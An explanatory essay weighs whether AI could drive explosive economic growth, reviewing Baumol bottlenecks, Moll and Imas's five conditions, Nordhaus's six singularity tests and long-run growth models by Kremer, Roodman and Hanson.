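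Economic growth slows as spending shifts toward industries with slow productivity growth, because statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Productivity rises 20% a year in factories and not at all in care. The economy at first grows 10% a year. After 25 years, the price of factory goods relative to care has fallen to a hundredth of its initial level, and their share of spending has fallen from 50% to 9%. Economic growth is now below 2%, even though factory productivity still rises 20% a year.

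Output has still more than tripled by then, growing nearly 5% a year on average. In this example, the Baumol effect ends a long period of unusually fast growth. Potlogea and Ho argue that such effects are overrated as an obstacle to faster growth.

Spending can also drift toward whatever gets cheaper, which speeds growth up. Nordhaus's test of consumer spending looks for this opposite drift.

### Can machines take over the bottlenecks?

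As the slow work becomes more expensive, automating it becomes more profitable. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether that would be enough to keep slow work from holding back growth. Besiroglu, a co-author of the review of explosive growth, expects money and AI research to flow toward whatever is limiting growth. For instance, if robots are scarce and mental work is cheap, investors will put money into robots.

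The economist Matt Clancy argues that rising wages have rewarded automation for more than a century. Machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who once did calculations by hand. Spending on research has grown too, yet American growth has stayed near 2%. To explain this, he gives a simple example in which automation frees 1% of researchers each year to work on the remaining tasks, while those tasks become 1% harder. The two changes cancel out, so growth stays steady. In this example, growth can accelerate only if automation speeds up or machines eventually do every task.

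Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably needs one or the other, but he thinks AI differs from earlier machines. Engineers used to automate one small step at a time and then had to reorganize the work around it. An AI with general abilities could take over many tasks at once, and firms can get more of it by buying more computing power. This is a good answer if AI systems become about as versatile as people, but if each new use still takes years of fitting software to a particular workplace, the history of automation is a better guide.

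He also argued that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI never learned to do a quarter of all tasks. That is optimistic but possible. In the model behind the table above, with workers free to move, a rise that large requires an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output rises about sevenfold.

Progress held back by a bottleneck can also raise output later, once the bottleneck eases. In the two-task example, doing a hundred times as much of the first task raised output only from 1 to 1.98. If a breakthrough then makes the second task ten times as productive, output jumps to 18. Without the earlier progress on the first task, the same breakthrough would have raised output only to 1.82. Besiroglu therefore expects bottleneck tasks to delay explosive growth but make it more sudden when it comes. In Jones and Tonetti's model too, growth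 explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They say AI would produce it only if five conditions all held, and they doubt this will happen within 10 to 15 years. They consider growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would already be more than double the usual rate.

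Even very capable AI would raise growth sharply only if automation were fast and reached the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and a stable capital share, automation adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth for each 1% of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Adding ten points would require machines to take over about 7% of those tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this rate has averaged 1.7% in private business since 1950, and only 4.2% even in the computer industry.

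Moll and Imas warn against thinking of AI as a million new workers added to the economy. A human worker can usually handle an entire job, including the parts nobody wrote down, while an AI that can do 90% of the job may still need a person to work with it. Slow adoption by businesses could delay the gains further.

For a growth singularity, people would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas say that messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods" could draw spending elsewhere. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined the relational sector as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. A concert or a therapy session might qualify. Better AI cannot fully replace such work because buyers want a person to do it.

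Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who expect a preference for human work to limit growth often underestimate AI that can flexibly do whatever a person does. This answers doubts about quality, but not the wish for human company. The share of work that must remain human matters more. If that share were only 5% and the rest became almost free, output could still rise 72-fold or more under the ceilings in the table, provided that workers could move between sectors. If half had to remain human, output could rise at most fourfold.

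Weak consumer demand could also limit growth. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's warning that a mass-market economy must eventually decline under full automation, because the people who lose their wages are also its customers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, describes a different danger, in which large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment and the shrinking consumer market may leave too little reward for AI innovation.

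When machines replace workers, the income that went to wages goes to the machines' owners, who can spend or invest it, and GDP counts both. Consumption can also grow while its share of output shrinks. If output rises tenfold and consumption falls from 80% of it to 40%, people still consume five times as much. But even when total income is high, firms won't build factories unless they expect buyers for their own products, and income concentrated among a few owners could make buyers harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay treats a general shortage of demand as a temporary problem that governments and central banks can correct, but even a temporary slump could matter for a forecast of only 10 or 15 years.

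The fourth condition is that AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since damage to one link can be very costly, for example if someone used an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. In the two-task economy, making one task a hundred times as productive less than doubled output, but cutting that task to a tenth of its original level would reduce output by 82%. But defenders can use the same AI to repair software, and a recovery could be quick. An attack would keep growth low for years only if it did lasting damage or made firms afraid to connect AI to important systems.

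Finally, a growth singularity would require automated research to make technology advance explosively. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Even if AI took over those decisions, the experiments could still take time.

The Foundation for American Innovation also questions the research estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use. In their calculation, growth can explode even if a 1% rise in capital, including AI workers, raises output by only 0.68%, because research adds the remaining 0.32%. The foundation expects the return to research to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough, and cites a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. It also argues that ideas don't help every industry equally. A better way to make pizza may not improve how hamburgers are made, so when people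 tire of pizza, progress has to start again in another industry.

These are reasonable doubts about using one number for all research. But falling research productivity alone does not show that growth would stay ordinary, since AI could increase the amount of research enormously. A constant return of 0.32 would already account for ideas getting harder to find. The disagreement is about whether the return would stay at that level with far more research than anyone has ever done.

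The five conditions for double-digit growth are not independent, because an AI that could handle messy jobs throughout the economy would probably be good at research too. If each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would therefore probably be higher than the 17% that independence implies. In theory, not every condition is strictly necessary either. Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model produces explosive growth with no technological progress, once AI workers are cheap enough. The first two conditions are harder to do without, because without them the economy soon depends on work or goods that machines cannot supply.

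### Energy, materials, construction and regulation

Growth could stay ordinary if AI can design things like power stations quickly but can't build them. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating every remote job probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs involve acting in the physical world. Explosive growth would also require robots to do much of that physical work. The article calls the case for explosive growth vaguer here, because that case assumes advances in thinking will carry over to physical tasks.

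Growth of 30% a year makes an economy almost 14 times larger in a decade. If it used energy and materials as it does now, it would need almost 14 times as much of each. Even if it used 5% less energy per unit of output every year, it would need about eight times as much. Ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about 30 times larger in a century, and the historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, says there aren't enough of the resources we now use for that.

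Construction also takes time. If a power station takes five years to build and the economy grows 30% a year, the economy will be 3.7 times its original size when the station opens. Investors would have to start building for customers who do not exist yet, and a delay at a single supplier could hold up many projects.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that such objections rarely come with numbers. A limit on the world's energy supply caps the size of the economy, but it doesn't by itself determine how fast the economy can approach that cap. They also report that growth models still predict explosive growth when investment takes time to become productive. Power stations, mines and robots can be added over time, and AI workers could help build them.

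Land and mineral deposits are harder to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.68 means that growth could explode even if such fixed inputs contributed almost a third of output. But their formula assumes that extra machines can make up for a shortage of land or minerals. If they are poor substitutes, a scarce mineral is a weak link just as a scarce worker is. The outcome again depends partly on research, in this case on whether it yields a replacement for the mineral.

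Physical construction can go much faster than it does in rich countries today. Besiroglu points to the double-digit growth of China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as they caught up with richer countries. This is good evidence that factories, roads and power lines can expand by 10% a year, but weaker evidence about AI-driven growth, because these countries could buy machines and copy methods that others had already developed. An economy at the technological frontier has to invent them first. Growth of 30% a year would also be far faster than most catch-up growth.

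Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to predictions of explosive growth. They consider most of these obstacles unlikely to prevent it, but regulation is one of those they take most seriously. They think governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI, though this would generally require lasting global cooperation. Countries and companies would have strong reasons not to cooperate, and cheaper training would make AI harder to control.

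Preventing explosive growth in one country is much easier than preventing it worldwide, and it requires no international agreement. Licensing rules could require a human doctor to approve every diagnosis, and planning disputes could delay power lines for years. If neighboring countries then grew much faster, voters and firms might demand looser rules, but getting them could take 10 or 15 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They caution that they are applying their models to an economy very different from any in which economists have tested them.

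### Whether or when

Much of this argument is about timing. Construction delays, slow adoption and a shortage of robots could keep growth below 10% until the 2040s without preventing an explosion later. Moll and Imas make no prediction for 2080 or 2100.

Researchers also disagree about whether growth can ever explode and keep accelerating. Some tasks may always need people, which would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti suggest comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports, though they claim only that people seem likely to keep such tasks for several decades. A hard limit on what physical processes can achieve, or a lasting worldwide restriction on AI, would limit growth too.

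Jones and Tonetti simulate three outcomes in the slow version of their model: machines eventually do every task, a small share of tasks always needs people, or the share that needs people keeps shrinking without reaching zero. If machines do every task, growth eventually explodes. If a small share always needs people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

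## What did Nordhaus's tests find?

In Nordhaus's model, several ordinary statistics change decades before growth becomes extraordinary. He looked for those changes in American data ending between 2012 and 2015. Two of his six tests were weakly positive and the other four were negative or ambiguous, and he concluded that the singularity was "not near".

Most of the predictions follow from the single assumption that the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor is above one. Capital's share of income then rises, information capital makes up more and more of the capital stock, and productivity growth speeds up. Nordhaus also expected capital to rise ever faster relative to output. In his last test, he looked for productivity growth that official statistics might have missed.

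| Prediction | American data | Verdict | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one | 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth accelerates | 1890–2014 | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015 | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital-output ratio rises at an accelerating rate | 1960–2012 | Negative | |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | 1960–2012 | Positive | Over 100 years |
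| Hidden productivity growth appears outside information technology | 1987–2014 | Negative | |

The six predictions share an assumption, so their results are not independent, and a simple tally of them is not very informative. The strength of the evidence from each test matters more.

### How easily does capital replace labor?

When firms in a competitive economy use more capital per hour of work, capital's income grows relative to labor's if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Nordhaus used this relationship to estimate the elasticity for American businesses outside farming. Assuming that new technology favored neither capital nor labor, he got 1.08 for 1948–2014 and 1.19 for the period starting in 1965. When he allowed for technology that steadily favored one or the other, the estimates fell to 0.66 and 0.83.

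An example shows why the two assumptions give such different answers. Suppose capital per hour rises 3% a year and capital's income rises 0.6% a year relative to labor's. If nothing else affects how income is divided, the elasticity is 1.25. But if biased technology alone would have raised capital's relative income by 1.2% a year, the extra capital must have lowered it by 0.6% a year, and the same figures imply an elasticity of about 0.83.

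Earlier studies did not settle the matter. Of those Nordhaus reviewed, one estimated 0.7 for American manufacturing and another estimated about 1.25 using data from many countries.

His model depends on information capital in particular, so he also estimated how its share of the capital stock responds to falling prices. For information-processing equipment, which includes computers and communications equipment, the elasticity was 1.57 over 1929–2015, but it fell from 1.70 in 1965–1989 to 1.03 in the 1990s and 0.71 after 2000. The elasticity for software was still above one after 2000, at 1.25.

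These figures measure how readily information capital replaces other capital, but a singularity requires it to replace labor. For example, a company that swaps its filing cabinets for a server raises information capital's share of the capital stock without replacing any clerks.

### Has productivity accelerated?

Nordhaus traced TFP growth decade by decade from 1890 to 2014. It rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was much lower after 1970, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. This is his clearest negative result, because a singularity is defined by accelerating growth. A positive result would have been harder to interpret, because productivity can speed up for many other reasons.

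Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that the statistics were missing much of what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus tested this by looking at the industries that buy information technology. Suppose better software lets an airline carry more passengers with the same planes and crews, but statisticians underestimate how much the software has improved. The airline's output then rises by more than its measured inputs explain, and the difference appears as faster TFP growth in air transportation.

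Nordhaus compared TFP growth by industry in 1987–2000 and 2000–2014 and found no general acceleration. Growth slowed in 20 of the 34 industries and industry groups he lists, including computers and electronics, where it fell from 11.0% to 4.5% a year. It rose in others, such as air transportation, where it went from 2.1% to 3.2%. The industries that accelerated included both heavy and light users of information technology.

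This method works best where output is easy to count, as with steel or corn. In finance and health care, statisticians may miss improvements in the output as well as in the software. An AI that made diagnoses more accurate could leave measured productivity unchanged.

The method also cannot detect improvements in what consumers buy for themselves, such as better phone cameras. Nordhaus argued that these are too small to matter. He put consumer purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of GDP and assumed that statistics understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. In his 2017 draft, he calculated that this would understate overall productivity growth by 0.025 points a year, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%). That is substantial next to TFP growth of 1.0%, but the understatement would hide an acceleration only if it kept growing.

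### Capital's share and the year 2100

Nordhaus measured capital's share of income as all income other than pay for labor. The share has risen about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and close to 0.5 points a year since 2000. He counted this as support for an approaching singularity, but said economists did not understand the cause of the rise well enough to connect it to information capital.

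Income other than pay includes much that is unrelated to machines replacing people, such as mineral royalties and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. It also includes some income that self-employed people earn by working. Its share of total income equals capital's true weight in production only if markets are competitive. If firms with few rivals raise their prices, profits and this share both rise, even if no machine has replaced a worker.

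Nordhaus extrapolated the trend to estimate when the share would reach 80%, the level at which growth in his simulation passes 20% a year. The share starts at about 40%, so at 0.47 percentage points a year it would take 85 years to get there. That puts the date at 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the years of data he used. At the slower pace of 0.2 points a year, it would take 200 years.

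He called this projection "primitive", and the 80% marker is as uncertain as the trend. With a constant labor force, output growth in his model equals capital's share multiplied by the growth rate of effective capital. At a share of 80%, output grows 20% a year if effective capital grows 25%, but only 4% if effective capital grows 5%. If effective capital grows 40% a year, a share of 50% is enough for 20% output growth. The projected date also assumes that growth cannot accelerate without a rising capital share, but it does in one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations.

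### Information capital's share of all capital

For this test Nordhaus used the value of private fixed assets published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that calculates American GDP.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
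| All intellectual property, including software and research | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |

Nordhaus scored this test as positive because information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% of total capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. If their share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 80% around 2150. Nordhaus gave no date himself, saying only that this would not happen within the next century.

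The positive result depends on a broad definition of information capital that includes intellectual property such as drug research and film rights. Information-processing equipment and software alone barely rose as a share of private assets, from 5.2% in 1990 to 5.3% in 2012.

The 80% marker also doesn't suit this test, because Nordhaus took it from his simulation, where it refers to capital's share of income. The simulation has only one kind of capital, so it cannot show what fraction of the capital stock would be information capital when growth takes off.

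### Should the capital-output ratio rise or fall?

Nordhaus compared the stock of private capital with the output of American businesses. The ratio of capital to output fell 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but it was too small a part of the capital stock to reverse the decline. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise at an accelerating rate if a singularity were near, so he scored the test as negative.

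Yet Nordhaus's model implies that the ratio of physical capital to output eventually falls. Once labor no longer matters, output per unit of capital grows as fast as the capital improves. If capital improves by 10% a year, the ratio halves about every seven years.

Nordhaus's prediction of a rising ratio refers to capital in "efficiency units", which count each asset by how much it can do. A new server that does the work of ten old ones counts as ten. The table shows how the two ratios differ if the labor force is constant and each unit of capital improves 10% a year. The growth rates of effective capital in the first and last rows are only examples. The middle row matches the point in his simulation where growth reaches 20%.

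| Capital's share of income | Growth of effective capital | Growth of output | Change in effective capital per unit of output | Change in physical capital per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 6% | +9% | −1% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | +5% | −5% |
| Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% | About 0% | −10% |

In these examples, the ratio of physical capital to output falls throughout. The ratio of effective capital to output rises, but its percentage growth rate falls to zero as the singularity approaches.

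Effective capital per unit of output would still rise enormously. In the usual form of the production function, with an elasticity of 1.25, this ratio is proportional to the fifth power of capital's share, so doubling the share from 40% to 80% requires a 32-fold rise in the ratio. After that, the ratio can only about triple as the share approaches 100%.

The official figures fall somewhere between physical and efficiency units, because statisticians adjust for the quality of computers and some other assets, but it is hard to do this fully. The falling ratio would be strong evidence against Nordhaus's model if they had adjusted fully for all capital, but the more improvements they missed, the weaker that evidence is.

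The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker that builds on Nordhaus's work, leaves this test out because the direction of the effect is ambiguous. Some kinds of capital might multiply before automation raises output much, but each unit should eventually produce more. Nordhaus's table marks the result "negative", but "ambiguous" would have been better there too. With that change, his case against a nearby singularity rests mainly on the fact that productivity growth has not sped up and the trends in capital are slow.

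### What consumers buy

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending toward products with fast productivity growth. Even a strongly positive result would not have been evidence of a singularity, because such a shift can raise growth only up to a limit.

Nordhaus used BEA data on prices and spending in 89 categories of consumption. From 1929 to 2012, the categories that became relatively cheap tended to lose share of spending, as the Baumol effect implies. When a category's relative price fell 10%, its share typically fell about 4.5%. For example, a category with 10% of spending would have dropped to a little over 9.5%.

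This drift slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect was small because the shares of fast- and slow-improving industries had changed little over the previous two decades.

The pattern was not stable. From 1990 to 2013, spending moved slightly toward the categories that became cheaper, though the relationship was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Results for information products were also mixed. From 1990 to 2012, the relative price of internet services fell 5.4% a year while their share of spending rose 24.7% a year. The price of video equipment fell 11.1% a year, but its share also fell.

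The full-period comparison covers only 48 categories. Internet access is not among them because it did not exist in 1929, so the long-run result leaves out some of the products most likely to show a shift toward information. The method also assumes that price changes reflect technology and are unrelated to the other reasons people spend more. If people buy more health care because they are richer or older, and its price also rises, buyers can look less responsive to prices than they are.

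### How the paper changed

Nordhaus circulated a first version in September 2015 and replaced it with the revised draft of January 2017, from which the figures above come. He published the article in the American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics in 2021. The list of tests seems to have changed early on. In an online discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant summarized six tests that included a faster fall in the price of capital and faster wage growth, but not the elasticity of substitution or hidden productivity. That list probably comes from the 2015 version, since the 2017 draft still has data on capital prices and wages in its appendix.

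The wage figures give the same result as the productivity figures. In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth speeds up, but real wages in private business grew 2.3% a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.6% in the 1990s and 1.5% from 2000 to 2013. Dropping this test was still reasonable, because wages need not rise before a singularity, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model.

The published article reaches the same overall verdict as the 2017 draft and, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, uses the same six supply-side tests. But Nordhaus presented the verdict more cautiously. In the published introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls the conclusion "tentative" and says that the tests can give "early warning signs". In the draft's introduction, he hoped to keep a "running scoreboard" on whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating.

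### Can old data reveal a new threshold?

In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson read the results as a failure of the model. By his count, the data contradicted four of its six predictions, and the other two implied that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. Separately from those six, he added that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one. Nordhaus was less definite in 2017, calling the results "ambiguous".

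Hanson called the paper a good standard for future work and did not conclude that a singularity was impossible. He asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fit the data better. Jones and Tonetti's later model partly meets that challenge, because one version matches the record of American private business and can still end in a growth explosion.

A commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper raised a more basic objection. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly only after it crosses some threshold, economic data from before that point won't show that the change is coming. Nordhaus's estimate of the elasticity of substitution has the same problem, because it comes from decades in which computers did payrolls and stored documents. A machine that could do a whole job might be a far better substitute for a worker, but data from those decades wouldn't show this.

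This is a sound objection to using the tests as a long-range forecast, because the date of 2100 assumes that capital will keep replacing labor at the pace of the early 2000s. A new kind of machine could change that pace at any time.

The objection is weaker when the tests are used to detect a change that has already begun. Even very capable AI would need chips, buildings and electricity, and would have to take over a large amount of work before it could raise growth to 20%. Investment, productivity or incomes should therefore start to change before then. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share of income rises for decades before growth reaches that rate. If the change took only two or three years, the same figures would give much less warning. His results can count against a singularity that was already well under way by about 2014, but they provide little evidence about one that would begin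 with later technology.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus also did not distinguish between two kinds of singularity, one in which growth becomes infinite at a fixed date and one in which it merely keeps accelerating. The distinction hardly matters for an early warning because the two look much the same at first.

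Participants in the discussion of the published article drew different lessons from it. The participant who summarized the tests saw real evidence against a singularity soon, because productivity was not speeding up and the trends in capital implied a wait of a century or more. Based only on economic arguments like these, this participant would probably have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still have allowed a meaningful chance of one soon. The participant also cautioned that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology would change.

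One objection Davidson (2021) considers in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* is that no part of the economy is growing explosively. An online summary of the report says he finds the lack of early signs a plausible objection and cites Nordhaus's indicators. But he thinks it counts mainly against explosive growth before 2050, because a later acceleration would leave time for the signs to appear.

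## How much can past growth tell us about what comes next?

Records of world economic growth going back to the first farms show an enormous acceleration, but Nordhaus's longest series, which starts in 1890, shows no lasting one. People who expect a growth singularity tend to cite the longer record, while those who doubt it cite the shorter one. Neither settles the matter, partly because the oldest figures are poor and partly because past trends will continue only if their causes do.

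### Growth over millennia

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains the long acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second is that, for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. Together they imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Some of Kremer's figures show how well this prediction fits the historical data.

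| Year | World population | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

From 10,000 BC to 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, which is close to proportional. Within that period, the growth rate tracked population much less closely. Population grew more than twice as fast in 1000 BC as in AD 1, even though there were less than a third as many people in 1000 BC. Since the 1960s the growth rate has fallen, which Kremer attributes to richer people having fewer children. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population.

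David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar rule to world output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the equation

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ,

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and random shocks push growth up or down at every moment. The exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. With data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates it at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Any B above zero can make output infinite at a finite date, and half of the model's simulated futures get there by 2047.

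That date moves a lot with the choice of data. Two other samples give 2041 and 2060. Data ending in 2000 give 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data made the date 16 years later. Data that also end in 2000 but use a different economist's estimates of early output give 2022.

The curve also predicts faster growth than the economy has had. With B at 0.55, output would have to have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019 to become infinite 28 years later. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Starting the same curve from that rate moves the date to the late 2060s. Roodman reports that growth has fallen increasingly far below the model's predictions since 1960. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, also finds that growth over the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend.

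Earlier curves of this kind have failed. Roodman recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population figures and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up or shrink sharply. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and accelerating growth gives way to a collapse.

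Robin Hanson fitted the same history with a few periods of steady growth instead of one accelerating curve. In a May 2000 draft of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), output doubles every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years once industry takes over completely. If the next jump in the growth rate matched one of the earlier ones, output would double in about one to two weeks. In the final version, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new period may begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

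Past growth supports the forecast only weakly, because the forecast rests on two or three earlier jumps. Hanson's preferred model in the draft put the next jump in 1976 or 1996 when it assumed that the industrial period would multiply output as much as the hunting or farming period had. Both dates had passed by the time of writing. The same model has industry overtaking the older kind of growth in 2020, which implies world growth of 5% to 6% by then, well above the actual rate.

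### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BC, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. He sets income at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier, and assumes that it rose and fell with population for most dates between then and 1500. His series therefore shows average income dipping after the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became better off.

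The population figures are shaky too. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examines newer archaeological data and finds that the best-grounded series are, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. He concludes that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that this may have been a single transition rather than the continuation of a 10,000-year acceleration.

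A plausible error in one population estimate is enough to erase the early acceleration. In Kremer's table, population grew an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times the listed figure, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slows. Roodman's margin of error for that date is 75%.

Roodman checked whether such errors matter by shifting the whole series down or up, changing the oldest figures most. The projected date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This suggests that a consistent bias in the old estimates would not change the date much. But the check is a weak test of errors that go up at one date and down at the next, and those are the errors that can create or hide an acceleration.

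Replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He still prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth periods, and because growth clearly kept accelerating for a long time after 1500, where the data are better. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, whereas any value above zero leads to a singularity. But he granted that growth may accelerate in episodes, since the world economy in 1820 was unexpectedly large under his model when fitted to data up to 1700. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past.

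The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. The record shows that growth rates can change by a large factor, so a forecast of 2% growth forever needs an argument, but it is a poor guide to whether or when they will change again.

### A century and a half near 2%

The short record is far better measured. Roodman puts growth in American income per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year, close to the 1.9% in the Dallas chart, which covers a shorter period. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers have all arrived since 1820. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy points out that these revolutions are hard to find in a chart of economic growth. AI's effect on growth might be just as hard to see.

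Besiroglu draws the opposite conclusion from the same chart, arguing that the steady record of growth has little bearing on AI. On this view, none of those inventions could replace a person, so growth still depended on how fast people had children, a limit that AI could remove.

We can't use the chart to choose between them. It also doesn't rule out that electricity and computers affected growth, because growth might have fallen without them as ideas got harder to find.

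Economists also lack a good explanation for why growth has been so steady. Semi-endogenous theory holds that economic growth ultimately depends on population growth, which fell in the United States from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so we might expect US economic growth to have slowed too. It may have kept up partly because Americans could use ideas from abroad and put more people into research. Roodman points out that constant growth almost never occurs in models where output affects every input, including population and technology. Economists usually get constant growth by assuming that something outside the model grows at a constant rate. Davidson argues in a report for Open Philanthropy that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out faster growth, given how much the growth rate changed before that.

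The recent record could also point to slower growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that TFP rises by a steady amount, not a steady percentage. If TFP stands at 100 and gains one point every year, it grows 1% this year but only 0.5% a year a century from now. The slowdown in TFP growth after 1970 in Nordhaus's series fits that pattern, but the acceleration before the 1950s doesn't.

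### How fragile is a projected date?

Even someone who accepts Nordhaus's model and his 80% marker can get almost any date out of it. With the usual production function, capital's income divided by labor's income is proportional to

(A × K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The logarithm of this ratio is called the log-odds of the capital share, and each year it rises by

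((σ − 1)/σ) × (h + capital growth − labor growth).

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25, capital improves 10% a year, the amount of capital grows 3% a year and labor is constant. The capital share would then take 86 years to rise from 30% to 80%. Capital earns $0.43 for every dollar labor earns at a 30% share and $4 at an 80% share, so the log of that ratio has to rise by 2.23. It rises by 0.2 × 13%, or 0.026, a year.

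| Elasticity σ | Yearly improvement h | Years from 30% to 80%, capital growth fixed at 3% | Years if people save a constant share of output | Output growth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 86 | 61 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 34 | 28 | 3.9% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 21 | 15 | 15.9% |

Fixing capital growth at 3% overstates the wait, because investment in Nordhaus's model speeds up along with output. The fourth column accounts for this, assuming that capital growth starts at 3% and that 5% of capital wears out each year.

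The last row doesn't describe today's economy. If all capital improved 50% a year, output would grow almost 16% a year while capital's share was still 30%. A sudden jump in h would therefore show up in output long before capital's share neared 80%.

Differences in the elasticity matter most near one, where Nordhaus's estimates lie. With h at 10% and capital growth fixed at 3%, the share takes 232 years to reach 80% at his estimate of 1.08 and 108 years at his estimate of 1.19. At his estimates of 0.66 and 0.83, which allow for biased technology, the share falls and never reaches 80%.

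Nordhaus's straight-line projection avoids these choices by extending the recent trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labor's share at 52.7% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3% for capital. At his pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in another 70 years. The date would be 2096 instead of 2100, well within his margin of 20 years.

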